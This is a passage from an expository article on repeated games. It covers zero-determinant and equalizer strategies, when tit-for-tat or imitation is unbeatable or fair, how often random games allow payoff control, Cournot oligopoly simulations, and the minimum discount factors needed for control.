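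The argument also applies to groups. Dimou and McAvoy note that several players can act together as X if they coordinate their actions, with everyone else as Y. In the four-player public goods game with r = 3, where contributing costs 1, a single player has no equalizer. If two players coordinate, their contributions add 3 to the combined payoff of the other two, who together can add only 1 to it by contributing themselves. The pair can therefore fix that combined payoff at any value from 1 to 3.

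## Fair strategies beyond the prisoner's dilemma

In deadlock, X cannot fix Y's payoff because Y's own action affects it more than X's does. A fair strategy instead controls X's *lead*, which is X's payoff minus Y's. Both players have the same influence on the lead because the game is *symmetric*, meaning that they have the same actions and that swapping their actions also swaps their payoffs. Y can therefore change the lead by defecting as much as X can, but in the opposite direction.

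With T = 3, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, X's lead is −3 after CD, +3 after DC and zero otherwise. Tit-for-tat makes CD and DC equally frequent whatever the payoffs are, so the leads cancel. Both players average 1 if Y always cooperates and 2 if Y always defects. The same reasoning works for every symmetric game with two players and two actions, including snowdrift and the stag hunt. (In the coordination game the players always tie, so there is nothing to enforce.)

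Matching pennies has two players and two actions but is not symmetric, since one player wants the coins to match and the other doesn't. If X wins by matching and plays tit-for-tat, Y can alternate heads and tails and win every round.

### Tit-for-tat with more actions

Tit-for-tat also fails in rock-paper-scissors, which is symmetric but has three actions. If X starts with rock and then copies Y's previous move, Y can win every round by playing paper, scissors, rock and repeating the cycle.

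Duersch and colleagues prove that tit-for-tat is essentially unbeatable in a symmetric two-player game exactly when the game is an *exact potential game*. Such a game has a potential, a single function of the two actions that changes by the same amount as the payoff of whichever player switches. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, the potential is 0 for CC, 2 for CD and DC, and 3 for DD. If X switches from cooperating to defecting, both the potential and X's payoff rise by 2 when Y cooperates and by 1 when Y defects.

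For symmetric games there is an equivalent condition that is easier to use. Each action x must have a score f(x) such that X's lead is always f(x) − f(y). In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 0. Under tit-for-tat, X's score in each round equals Y's score in the round before, so over n rounds almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[f(x_t)-f(y_t)\big]=f(x_1)-f(y_n).$$

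The total equals the lead X would get in a single round by playing X's first action against Y's last, so neither player can ever be ahead by more than the largest lead possible in one round.

If instead no such scores exist, there are three actions a, b and c for which a's lead over b plus b's lead over c differs from a's lead over c. If Y cycles through these actions against tit-for-tat, Y's gains and losses over three rounds don't cancel. Reversing the cycle reverses the sign of the total, so one of the two directions gives Y a net gain every three rounds, and Y's total gain grows without limit.

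Many games in economics have scores. A game has them if each player's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on their own action, a part that depends on the other player's action, and a part that stays the same when the players swap actions. In a minimum-effort game, for example, each player gets the smaller of the two efforts minus the cost of their own. The smaller effort stays the same when the players swap actions, so an action's score is minus its cost.

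Ueda showed that tit-for-tat is a fair ZD strategy, meaning one that enforces equal payoffs, in exactly the games where it is unbeatable. This equivalence doesn't hold for strategies such as Grim.

### Games without cycles

Where tit-for-tat fails, another strategy may still be fair. Duersch and colleagues give a game with three actions, which we can call strong, middle and weak. X's lead is:

| X's action | Y plays strong | Y plays middle | Y plays weak |
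|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | +1 | +10 |
| Middle | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Weak | −10 | −1 | 0 |

No scores fit this table, because strong would have to beat weak by 1 + 1 = 2 rather than 10. Against tit-for-tat, Y can repeatedly play weak against middle, strong against weak and middle against strong. Y loses 1, wins 10 and loses 1, for a net gain of 8 every three rounds.

But X never earns less than Y when playing strong and never earns more when playing weak, so the game meets the two-action condition for equal payoffs. X can limit itself to these two actions, switching from strong to weak with probability equal to one tenth of X's lead, and from weak to strong with probability equal to one tenth of Y's lead. Against the cycle that beats tit-for-tat, X's expected leads settle at +1, +9 and −10, which sum to zero.

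Ueda generalized this in the 2022 paper that proved that the two-action condition is necessary for ZD strategies. A *generalized rock-paper-scissors game* contains some set of actions in which every action loses to another action in the set. Ueda proved that any symmetric two-player game without such a set has a fair ZD strategy, unless the players always tie.

Since the game has no such set, any collection of actions includes at least one that loses to no other action in it. The proof orders the actions by picking one like this from the full list, removing it, and repeating with what remains until a single action is left. The first action picked never loses, and the last never beats any other, because each of the others was picked while the last was still on the list. X can therefore score at least as much as the opponent by playing the first action, and at most as much by playing the last.

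The converse is false. Ueda's counterexample adds two actions to rock-paper-scissors, and both players get 0 whenever either of them uses one. The new actions meet the two-action condition, even though the game still contains the rock-paper-scissors cycle. This example is rather degenerate, since X can tie every round by repeating a new action. A less degenerate example adds to rock-paper-scissors one action that beats the other four and one that loses to the other four. X can enforce equal payoffs by moving between the best action and the worst, even though rock, paper and scissors still form a cycle.

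### Unbeatable imitation

The same cycles determine whether Y can exploit a player who copies success. Under *imitate-if-better*, X copies Y's last action if Y did better in that round, and otherwise repeats its own. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Unbeatable imitation*, call a strategy a money pump if an opponent can build up an unlimited lead against it. They show that imitate-if-better is a money pump only in games of the rock-paper-scissors type. The idea came from an experiment, described in an earlier version of the paper (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010), in which people played a two-firm market game against computer programs. On average, they easily beat every program except the one that imitated the more successful player.

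Every time Y wins a round, X moves to an action that beats X's previous one. If there are no cycles, X can never return to an action after leaving it this way, so in a game with k actions Y can win at most k − 1 rounds. If there is a cycle and X starts inside it, Y can win every round by choosing the action in the cycle that beats X's current one, and X will keep moving around the cycle.

Imitate-if-better is unbeatable in games without cycles, but like Grim it isn't fair. In the prisoner's dilemma, once Y has exploited X, X copies the defection and never cooperates again, because a defector never earns less than its opponent in a round. Ueda's ZD strategies are fair, and they also exist in some games with cycles, such as the game with a best and a worst action, where imitation is subject to a money pump if X starts with rock.

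### Equality in every symmetric game

Rock-paper-scissors has no fair ZD strategy, but X can make the players' expected payoffs equal by playing each action a third of the time. X can enforce equality in every symmetric two-player game with finitely many actions if there is no discounting.

To see why, consider a single round in which X tries to maximize its lead over Y and Y tries to minimize it. This game is zero-sum and symmetric, so its value is zero. By the minimax theorem, X therefore has a mixed action whose expected lead is at least zero whatever Y does. If each player instead tries to finish behind the other, the game is still zero-sum and symmetric, so X also has a mixed action whose expected lead is at most zero whatever Y does. X needs these two mixed actions to enforce a lead of zero, and the interval of enforceability for the lead is the single point zero.

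For an example where no single mixture is enough, add a fourth action to rock-paper-scissors, called forfeit. It loses to the other three and ties with itself. Every action except forfeit loses to something else in the cycle, so none of them can keep X level or ahead, and X has no fair ZD strategy. But an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors never leaves X behind in expectation, and forfeiting never leaves X ahead. The strategy that combines them is simple:

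- If Y played rock, paper or scissors in the last round, X picks one of these three at random.
- If Y forfeited, X forfeits.

This is tit-for-tat applied to the choice between playing and forfeiting. X gains 2 points on Y each time Y starts forfeiting and loses 2 each time Y starts playing again. These events alternate, and in all other rounds X's expected gain on Y is zero.

| Symmetric game | Tit-for-tat is fair | Imitate-if-better is unbeatable | A fair ZD strategy exists | X can enforce equality |
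|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, deadlock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong, middle, weak | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors with a best and a worst action | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors with forfeit | No | No | No | Yes |

Dimou and McAvoy prove a result that agrees with this. They consider any quantity that changes sign when the players swap actions, as the lead does in a symmetric game. Such a quantity defines a symmetric zero-sum game with value zero. They conclude that if X can enforce a zero average by repeating one mixed action, this works with any discount factor, and that otherwise X can enforce it only without discounting. Rock-paper-scissors belongs to the first case, and the prisoner's dilemma and the game with forfeit belong to the second. Their statement that equality in symmetric games requires an undiscounted game is therefore too broad.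 It holds for the prisoner's dilemma, which they are discussing there, but not for rock-paper-scissors.

### A small bonus

All of this depends on exact symmetry. Suppose X receives a bonus of 0.1 in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the players do. If Y always cooperates, X gets 0.1 more than Y in each round X cooperates and 5.1 more in each round X defects. X therefore finishes at least 0.1 ahead on average, so no strategy for X can make the payoffs equal. Any positive bonus has this effect. X also cannot equalize the payoffs if X instead loses 0.1 in every round, because X then finishes at least 0.1 behind a Y who always defects.

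The bonus does not affect equalizers, because they depend only on Y's payoffs. Equalizers would still exist after small changes to Y's payoffs, because X can fix Y's payoff anywhere from 1 to 3 and small changes only shift the ends of this range. But X can fix its own lead at only one value, which is zero in the original game and 0.1 with the bonus. Tit-for-tat enforces this lead in both games.

If any of the eight payoffs change by small amounts, X is still well behind after CD and well ahead after DC, so whether X can enforce equality depends only on the leads after CC and DD. X must not be ahead after CC, or X would finish ahead of a Y who always cooperates. X must also not be behind after DD, or X would finish behind a Y who always defects. If both conditions hold, X can enforce equality, because cooperating keeps X level or behind and defecting keeps X level or ahead.

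| Change to X's payoffs | X's lead after CC | X's lead after DD | Can X enforce equality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.1 more in every outcome | +0.1 | +0.1 | No |
| 0.1 less in every outcome | −0.1 | −0.1 | No |
| 0.1 more after CC only | +0.1 | 0 | No |
| 0.1 less after CC only | −0.1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.1 less after CC, 0.1 more after DD | −0.1 | +0.1 | Yes |

In the last case X can fix the lead at any value from −0.1 to +0.1, so a further small change would not destroy X's control. Asymmetry can therefore make equality either impossible or more secure. In the asymmetric donation game, mutual cooperation leaves X 1 point behind and mutual defection leaves the players level, so X can also fix the lead there, anywhere from −1 to 0.

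In practice, nobody measures payoffs exactly. If an error in the common scale slightly overstates X's payoff in every outcome, a strategy that seems to equalize payoffs will leave a small constant gap between them. The gap is no larger than the error, so the payoffs are still approximately equal.

### Several opponents

With several opponents, X generally cannot match each one's payoff, because the opponents may earn different amounts. X can still aim to match their average payoff.

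In the public goods game, everyone gets the same share of the pool, so two players' payoffs differ only if one contributed and the other didn't. Suppose contributing costs 1 and a fraction z of X's opponents contribute, so they pay z on average. X's payoff minus their average payoff is then z − 1 if X contributes and z if X doesn't. X can enforce equality by contributing with a probability equal to the fraction of opponents who contributed in the last round. This works for any number of players, and for any multiplication factor r because r affects everyone's payoff equally. In contrast, a single player in a large group can use an equalizer only if r is barely above 1.

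A player might instead want to avoid falling behind any opponent. Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable Games and Unbeatable Strategies*, extends the idea of a game without cycles to this goal. A symmetric game with any number of players is *unexploitable* if every set of actions includes one that earns its user at least as much as every other player when the others also choose from that set. The ordering argument then gives X a best action and a worst one, and X can make X's average payoff equal to the long-run average of the highest opponent payoff in each round. The best-off opponent may change from round to round, so this average is at least as high as any single opponent's. Ueda also proves that imitate-if-better, which now copies the best-off opponent, is unbeatable in these games.

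The public goods game is unexploitable. A player who withholds is never behind anybody, and a player who contributes is never ahead of the best-off opponent. Ueda's strategy for it is to contribute only if all the others contributed in the last round. With one opponent, this is tit-for-tat, and so is the strategy of matching the contributing fraction. With more opponents they differ. Suppose there are four players and r = 1.6, and that two of X's opponents always contribute while the third never does:

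| X's strategy | X | Each contributor | Free rider | Opponents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the contributing fraction | 0.40 | 0.07 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| Contribute only if all others did | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Matching the fraction gives X the opponents' average payoff but lets the free rider earn far more than X. The stricter strategy gives X the same payoff as the free rider, but it lowers the two contributors' payoffs.

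### Firms choosing how much to produce

In a *Cournot oligopoly*, several firms make the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price falls as their total output rises. In the simulations from *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, the price is 2 minus total output and cannot fall below zero, each unit costs 1 to make, and each firm can produce up to 2.5 units.

No firm can use an equalizer in this market. Whatever X does, its rivals earn zero if they produce nothing, and lose 2 if they produce 2 units between them, because the price is then zero. The paper uses these two cases to rule out two-point equalizers, but they also rule out every other kind, because X cannot make the rivals' payoff the same in both.

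X can nevertheless match the rivals' average profit. X's lead over that average is

$$(\text{price}-\text{unit cost})\times(\text{X's output}-\text{rivals' average output}).$$

With N firms, let X produce 1/N. If every firm did this, total output would be 1 and the price would equal the unit cost, as under perfect competition. If the rivals produce less than 1/N on average, the price is above cost and X earns more than their average because it sells more units. If they produce more, the price is below cost and X loses less than their average because it sells fewer units. If X instead produces 2.5 units, the price is zero and X loses at least as much as the rivals do on average. X can therefore enforce equality with the rivals' average profit by switching between these two outputs.

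Tit-for-tat would not have the same effect, even with two firms. Duersch and colleagues list the linear Cournot duopoly among the exact potential games, but their version lets the price go below zero. If the price cannot fall below zero, a firm's payoff leads over a tit-for-tat rival need not cancel over a repeating cycle of outputs. For example, a firm that cycles through outputs of 0, 1 and 1.5 gains 0.25 on the rival every three rounds.

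The paper also simulates X's strategy against rivals who learn. With two firms, the learner chooses between an output of 1/4, half the total output that maximizes the firms' joint profit, and 1/3, the equilibrium output of the one-round game. The learner came to produce 1/4 in every round, and the paper concludes that X's strategy promotes collusion.

However, only the learner's output is collusive. X produces 1/2 in most rounds, so total output is at least 3/4 and customers pay at most 1.25, compared with 2/3 and 1.33 in the one-round equilibrium. Each firm earns about 0.054 per round, less than half the equilibrium profit of 0.111, partly because X occasionally floods the market at a large loss.

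The learner's choice also has a simpler explanation than X's control. The learning rule compares profits in the current round. When X produces 1/2, the learner earns 0.063 by producing 1/4 and 0.056 by producing 1/3. When X floods the market, the learner loses less by producing less. The learner would therefore settle on 1/4 even against a firm that always produced 1/2 and enforced nothing.

With three firms, X's usual output is 1/3, and the two learners choose between 1/6 (the collusive output) and 1/4 (the equilibrium output). When X produces 1/3, a learner's profit in the round is:

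| Learner's output | Other learner produces 1/6 | Other learner produces 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| 1/4 | 0.063 | 0.042 |

A learner gains by producing more if the other holds back, and otherwise producing more makes no difference. The learners ended up producing 1/4 in most rounds, cutting back to 1/6 only in response to a flood, and earned about 0.040 each. They would have earned 0.050 each by always producing 1/6. X still matched their average profit but could not control how they treated each other.

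The paper proves that a group of firms can also coordinate to make its average profit equal that of the remaining firms. If all but one firm joined such a group, the last firm would have no other outsider to compete with, and the paper predicts that the group could then lead that firm to collude.

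## How rare payoff control is

Every prisoner's dilemma allows an equalizer, but deadlock and the Cournot market do not. These few games are a poor guide to how common control is, because researchers study them for other reasons. Another approach is to generate payoff tables at random and calculate how often X can fix Y's payoff. The answer depends heavily on whether X must use a ZD strategy or may use any strategy.

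No published work seems to estimate how rare payoff control is. The nearest results concern random zero-sum games and random points in space. Most of the probabilities below are new calculations that combine those results with the two-action condition and the interval of enforceability. The calculations assume an undiscounted game in which X has m actions and Y has n. Each of Y's payoffs is an independent draw from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. X's payoffs don't matter for an equalizer.

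### Control with single actions

A ZD equalizer needs two actions of X's such that Y's lowest payoff under one is at least Y's highest under the other. Take any two of X's actions. Between them they give Y 2n possible payoffs, and only the ranking of these payoffs matters. The n highest are equally likely to occupy any n of the 2n places in the table. The pair passes only if they all fall under the same action, which can happen in two ways, so the probability is

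$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

The probability is 1/3 if Y has two actions, 1/10 for three, 1/126 for five and 1/92,378 for ten. It falls because each extra action for Y adds two payoffs that must be on the correct side of the dividing value.

If X has m actions, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of them, so X's chance is at most m(m − 1)/2 times the chance for a single pair. It is usually somewhat smaller, because several pairs can pass in the same game. When both players have three actions, the bound is 3/10 and the exact probability is 8/35, or about 23%. When both have ten, X has 45 pairs, and the chance is at most 1 in 2,053.

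The range of values X can fix also narrows as Y's number of actions, n, grows. If payoffs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the range for a pair that passes has an average width of 1/(2n + 1), which is a fifth of the payoff scale when Y has two actions and less than a twentieth when Y has ten.

Saddle points become rare in a similar way. A saddle point is an entry in a payoff table that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. If a zero-sum game has one, neither player needs to mix. *The Probability that a Random Game is Unfair* (Cover, 1966) cites a 1957 result by A. J. Goldman that a random m × n table has a saddle point with probability m!n!/(m + n − 1)!. This probability is 2/3 when each player has two actions and 1 in 9,238 when each has ten.

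### Mixing in two-by-two games

Mixed actions make control much more common. If both players have two actions, Y's four payoffs can come in 24 orders, all equally likely. What X can do depends on where the two highest payoffs are:

| Y's two highest payoffs occur | Orders | Example | Values X can fix for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the same action of X's | 8 | Prisoner's dilemma | A range |
| On a diagonal | 8 | Coordination game | One |
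| Under the same action of Y's | 8 | Deadlock | None |

X has a ZD equalizer only in the top row. On a diagonal, Y's best reply depends on which action X takes, so X can mix the two actions to make Y's replies equally good. Counting these mixtures raises X's chance of having an equalizer from 1/3 to 2/3. In the bottom row, one of Y's actions gives Y a higher payoff than the other whatever X does, and X has no equalizer of any kind.

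### When one fixed mixture is enough

In larger games, X may still be able to fix Y's payoff by repeating a single mixture. Suppose Y has three actions. Each of X's actions then corresponds to a point in the plane. The first coordinate is how much more Y gets from Y's second action than from Y's first, and the second coordinate is how much more Y gets from Y's third action than from Y's first. Mixing X's actions gives a weighted average of their points. If that average is the origin, all three of Y's actions give Y the same payoff. So if X also has three actions, a single mixture can fix Y's payoff exactly when the triangle formed by X's three points contains the origin.

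J. G. Wendel worked out in 1962 how often random points surround the origin in this way. Morrison (2013), in *From bocce to positivity*, reached the same question through games of bocce, in which players throw eight balls towards a small target ball. If each ball is as likely to land at any spot as at the spot directly across the target from it, the chance that all eight land to one side of the target is 1/16.

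The proof in the plane uses the fact that if k points all lie on one side of a line through the origin, exactly one of them has all the others within the half-turn anticlockwise from it. Each point has probability 1/2^(k−1) of being that one, because each of the other k − 1 points has an even chance of being in the correct half. The k cases can't overlap, so the probability that all the points lie on one side of such a line is k/2^(k−1). For three points this is 3/4, which leaves X a 1/4 chance of having a suitable mixture.

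To apply this to payoffs, we need one more assumption, that the distribution of Y's payoffs is symmetric about its centre, as a normal or uniform distribution is. With n actions for Y, the points lie in n − 1 dimensions, and Wendel's theorem gives X's chance as

$$\frac{1}{2^{m-1}}\sum_{j=n-1}^{m-1}\binom{m-1}{j}.$$

This is the probability of getting at least n − 1 heads in m − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With ten actions each, that means nine heads in nine tosses, a probability of 1/512. The probability is zero if X has fewer actions than Y. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (2021) notes that it reaches one half when the number of points is twice the number of dimensions. X therefore needs 18 actions to have an even chance when Y has ten.

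The theorem allows X's actions to differ. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) states it for any random points whose joint distribution stays the same when some of them are reflected through the origin. Some of X's actions can therefore give Y higher payoffs overall than others, since adding the same amount to all of Y's payoffs under one action doesn't move that action's point.

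A fixed mixture is an especially robust way to control payoffs when Y can leave the game. *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control* (Kangas, 2026) studies games that Y can end after any round, as long as the expected number of rounds is finite. If X relies on later rounds to correct an earlier surplus, Y can leave before the correction. Kangas proves that X can enforce a relation in these games only if it holds in expectation within every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, no mixture makes Y's two actions pay the same, so X can no longer use an equalizer strategy. In snowdrift, with the payoffs used earlier, X can cooperate with probability 1/3, and Y then expects 5/3 per round from either action. Half of all random two-by-two games have a mixture that makes Y's two actions pay the same.

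### Any strategy at all

The chance that one mixture suffices is only a lower bound on X's chance of control, because X can also move between a kind mixture and a harsh one. The exact probability is harder to find but simple to bound.

G is the highest payoff Y can guarantee, and L is the lowest upper limit Y can put on their own payoff. X can fix Y's payoff if G ≤ L. If G ≥ L, Y can fix their own payoff anywhere from L to G, using one mixture that secures at least G and another that yields at most L. In deadlock, for example, Y can fix their own average payoff at any value from 1 to 2. Dimou and McAvoy's criterion implies that at least one player can fix Y's payoff in every finite two-player game.

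If both players have the same number of actions and the payoffs are random, then by symmetry each player is equally likely to be able to fix Y's payoff. At least one of them always can, so each player's probability is at least 1/2.

In a large game, X's chance of being able to fix Y's payoff can't be much higher than 1/2. Both players can fix Y's payoff only if G = L. With random payoffs, this has probability zero unless both players have the same number of actions, n, and X has a mixture that makes all of Y's actions pay the same. By Wendel's theorem, such a mixture exists with probability 1/2^(n−1), so X's chance is at most 1/2 + 1/2^n.

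| Actions for each player | X has a ZD equalizer | One fixed mixture is enough | X has some equalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 23% | 25% | 50% to 62.5% |
| 5 | At most 7.9% | 6.3% | 50% to 53.1% |
| 10 | At most 0.05% | 0.2% | 50% to 50.1% |

Most random games have no ZD equalizer, and almost no large ones do. But when both players have the same number of actions, X has some strategy that fixes Y's expected payoff in at least half of random games. In large games, nearly all of this control comes from moving between two mixtures of actions.

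Cover concluded that large games tend to strongly favour the player with more actions. The study considered random zero-sum games with payoffs symmetric about zero, and found the probability that a player with m actions has a mixed strategy whose expected payoff is positive against each of the opponent's n actions. This probability equals the chance of getting at most m − 1 heads in m + n − 1 fair coin tosses.

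We can measure Y's payoffs from the centre of their distribution, so that the centre is zero. The probability that X has a mixture guaranteeing Y more than zero is then Cover's probability, P. By symmetry, the probability that X has a mixture holding Y below zero is also P. X has both mixtures with probability at least 2P − 1, and can then fix Y's payoff at zero. If X has neither, X has no equalizer, so the probability that X has one is at most 2P.

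When X has 18 actions and Y has 10, P is 93.9%, so X has an equalizer in at least 87.8% of games. If the numbers are reversed, X has one in at most 12.2%. In very large games, even a modest proportional advantage in actions makes an equalizer likely. If X has 1,000 actions and Y has 900, X's chance of having one is at least 97%.

### Equal payoffs in random games

Enforcing equal payoffs is more demanding because X must hold its lead over Y at exactly zero, whereas an equalizer can fix Y's payoff at any value. Suppose X's payoffs are also drawn independently, from the same distribution as Y's. Two given actions of X pass the two-action condition if X is never behind under one and never ahead under the other. The probability of this is 2/4^n, which is 1/8 when Y has two actions and 1/524,288 when Y has ten. In two-by-two games, mixing does not raise the 1/8. But Cover's result also applies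 to the lead, because the lead's distribution is symmetric about zero. An X with 18 actions to Y's ten can therefore enforce equal payoffs in at least 87.8% of games.

Symmetric games are different, because swapping the players only reverses the lead. With n actions for each player, a fair ZD strategy requires one action that never loses to any other and one that never wins. If each action is equally likely to beat or lose to each other action, independently, a random symmetric game has both with probability

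$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2^{2n-3}}.$$

This share is 1 for two actions, 3/4 for three, 3/8 for four and about 1 in 1,456 for ten. The remaining quarter of three-action games are versions of rock-paper-scissors, where X can enforce equal payoffs by playing the same mixed strategy every round.

With four actions, by contrast, a single mixture almost never enforces equal payoffs. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) proves that the best mixture in a random symmetric zero-sum game uses an odd number of actions, except in cases with probability zero. With four actions, it therefore omits at least one, and an opponent who plays an omitted action normally loses on average. So in the 5/8 of four-action games without a fair ZD strategy, X has to move between two mixtures. The previous section showed that this always works in an undiscounted symmetric game, so the probability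 that X can enforce equality is 1 for any number of actions.

### Real games are not random

The games people play don't have independently drawn payoffs. Many of the games researchers study are social dilemmas, in which each player can give up some payoff to help the other. If X's help affects Y's payoff more than Y's own choice does, X has the kind action and the harsh action that an equalizer needs.

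The standard two-by-two dilemmas illustrate this. Among the 24 orders of T, R, P and S, there are four in which R and T, the payoffs Y can get when X cooperates, are the two highest:

| Order of payoffs | Usual name |
|---|---|
| T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| T > R > S > P | Snowdrift |
| R > T > P > S | Stag hunt |
| R > T > S > P | Harmony |

In the harmony game, cooperating is always better for both players, so there is no dilemma. The other three games are the best-known social dilemmas with two players and two actions. X has an equalizer in all three, compared with a third of random games.

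The payoffs in the random model are also independent of each other. Suppose instead that Y's payoff is the sum of two parts, the first depending only on X's action and the second only on Y's. Dimou and McAvoy's results imply that X has an equalizer exactly when the first part has at least as wide a range as the second. If both players have the same number of actions and we draw both parts from the same distribution, this happens half the time. X then needs only one kind action and one harsh one, even when each player has ten actions. With independent payoffs, the chance of an equalizer at that size was less than 1 in 2,000. In the donation game, X always has an equalizer, because the benefit X can give is larger than the cost Y can avoid.

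Exact potential games have a similar structure. Ueda proved in 2023 that every two-player exact potential game has a ZD strategy, apart from trivial cases. Each player's payoff is the potential plus an amount that depends only on the other player's action. Subtracting one payoff from the other cancels the potential and leaves a sum of two terms, each depending on one player's action. Whichever player can change this difference more can fix it at some value, but can't necessarily fix the opponent's payoff.

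The random model underestimates how often two-player social dilemmas allow control, but this doesn't show that control is common in other games. Researchers first found ZD strategies in the prisoner's dilemma and then looked for them in public goods games and other social dilemmas, so the published examples overrepresent games that allow control.

Even a social dilemma can lack an equalizer if the group is large. In the public goods game with N players, X can fix the others' combined payoff only if the multiplication factor r is at most N/(N − 2). If r were equally likely to take any value between 1 and N, the probability of meeting this condition would be 2/[(N − 1)(N − 2)], which is 1/3 with four players, 1/36 with ten and about 1 in 4,900 with a hundred.

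### Rare is not the same as fragile

Even if few games allow payoff control, a game that does can still allow it after small changes to its payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, K = 2 is 1 point from each end of X's range. We could therefore change each of Y's four payoffs by up to 1 point, up or down, and X could still hold Y at 2 by adjusting its strategy.

X can get close to the target without knowing the exact payoffs. If X keeps using the strategy designed for the original payoffs, Y's average is still 2 when calculated with those payoffs. So if no payoff has changed by more than 0.1, Y's true average lies between 1.9 and 2.1.

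A target at the end of the range has no such margin. With K = 3, for instance, any fall in Y's payoff from mutual cooperation makes the target impossible for X to enforce, although X can still choose a slightly lower one.

Even when X can fix Y's payoff at only one value, this ability survives small changes to the game's payoffs, although the value itself may change. If the payoff for matching on the first action in the coordination game rises from 2 to 2.1, X can still fix Y's payoff by choosing that action with probability 0.323 instead of 0.333, but only at about 0.677 instead of 0.667. The same is true of the battle of the sexes, where Ueda and Fujita found that 2/3 is the only possible target.

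A small change in payoffs can remove a ZD equalizer even when X can still fix Y's payoff in another way. In the earlier stag hunt, X could fix Y's payoff only at 8, which is what Y got from hunting alone. If hunting alone pays Y 8.1 when X also hunts alone, the ZD equalizer disappears, because neither of X's actions guarantees Y at least as much as Y could get under the other. X can still hold Y at about 8.02 by hunting the stag with probability 0.802 in every round. If that payoff is 7.9 instead of 8.1, X keeps the ZD equalizer and can choose any target from 7.9 to 8. Borderline cases like the original game depend on exact ties, which have probability zero in random games.

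Enforcing equal payoffs in a symmetric game is the clearest case of control that is common but fragile, since a constant bonus for one player can destroy it. X can also equalize payoffs in one eighth of random two-by-two games, but there X earns strictly less than the opponent under one action and strictly more under the other. A sufficiently small bonus changes neither fact, so X can still enforce equality.

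## Short games, errors and changing games

An equalizer cancels Y's gains by changing what X does next, so it needs a next round. If both players know which round is the last, X has no equalizer in the prisoner's dilemma, however long the game. If two opponents play identically until the last round, when one cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets at least 1 point more, and X has no later round in which to offset that gain. In a game that may end after any round, X can respond if the game continues, so X can have an equalizer if the chance of another round is high enough.

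### The shortest game an equalizer can control

If X plays an equalizer, then at any stage Y's expected payoff from the rest of the game is the same however Y plays, but depends on whether X is about to cooperate or defect. Let W be the difference between these two cases, in points, with later rounds discounted.

To find W, let Y match X's action in the current round. Y gets R if X cooperates and P if X defects. X then cooperates next with probability p_CC in the first case and p_DD in the second, so

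$$W=(R-P)+\delta\,(p_{CC}-p_{DD})\,W\;\le\;\frac{R-P}{1-\delta}.$$

W is largest when X always cooperates after CC and never cooperates after DD.

If X cooperates, Y gains T − R by defecting. X has to become less likely to cooperate next, by enough to cost Y exactly that amount. The probability can fall by at most 1, so X can take back at most δW. If X defects, Y gives up P − S by cooperating, and X can repay at most δW. Neither T − R nor P − S can therefore exceed δ(R − P)/(1 − δ), which means

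$$\delta\;\ge\;\max\left(\frac{T-R}{T-P},\;\frac{P-S}{R-S}\right).$$

Genki Ichinose and Naoki Masuda derived this threshold in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* and showed that an equalizer exists whenever δ is at or above it. With the usual payoffs the two fractions are 1/2 and 1/3, so δ must be at least 1/2, which means the game must last at least two rounds on average. In the donation game both fractions equal c/b.

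The first fraction is also the discount factor at which Grim starts to deter defection. In both cases, X's strongest response is to replace mutual cooperation with mutual defection for the rest of the game. Grim only has to make defection unprofitable, but an equalizer has to make Y's loss equal Y's gain.

### Why the first move matters

In the undiscounted game, X's strategy (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3) holds Y's payoff at 2 whatever X's opening move. With a discount factor of δ = 0.8, the same strategy no longer fixes Y's payoff. If X cooperates with probability 1/2 in the first round, Y gets 2.16 by always defecting and 1.90 by always cooperating.

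To correct the strategy, imagine that X plays many such games in a row, opening afresh whenever one ends. After any outcome, X's next action is a response with probability δ and an opening move with probability 1 − δ. If X opens with cooperation with probability p₀ and would respond with probability p, X's overall probability of cooperating next is

$$\delta p+(1-\delta)\,p_0.$$

The switching argument applies to this overall probability, which therefore has to take the values that p alone took in the undiscounted game. For K = 2, p₀ = 1/2 and W = 10/3, this gives:

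| Outcome (X, Y) | Overall probability needed | X's response if the game continues |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| CD | 0.1 | 0 |
| DC | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| DD | 0.3 | 0.25 |

Every opponent now gets exactly 2. With the same responses, every opponent gets 2.33 if X always opens with cooperation and 1.67 if X always opens with defection. The strategy is an equalizer with any opening move, as Ichinose and Masuda found, but the opening move affects the value it enforces. X can hold Y at 3 only by opening with cooperation and never defecting first, and at 1 only by opening with defection and never cooperating first.

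X relies more on the opening move as the game gets shorter. At δ = 1/2, only one set of responses is left, (1, 0, 1/2, 0), and X chooses the target entirely through the opening move, with K = 1 + 2p₀. X can still choose any target from 1 to 3, but can't fix any of them when δ is below 1/2.

### Other games and other relations

Dimou and McAvoy give a formula for the minimum discount factor in any finite two-player game and for any quantity φ that X wants to average zero. As before, X needs a kind mixed action and a harsh one. Let M₊ and m₊ be the highest and lowest values of φ against the kind one, and M₋ and m₋ the highest and lowest against the harsh one. If m₊ is greater than M₋, X can use this pair when

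$$\delta\;\ge\;\max\left(\frac{M_+-m_+}{M_+-M_-},\;\;\frac{M_--m_-}{m_+-m_-}\right).$$

The minimum discount factor is the lowest value of this expression over all such pairs. If X can enforce the relation by repeating one mixed action, no minimum applies.

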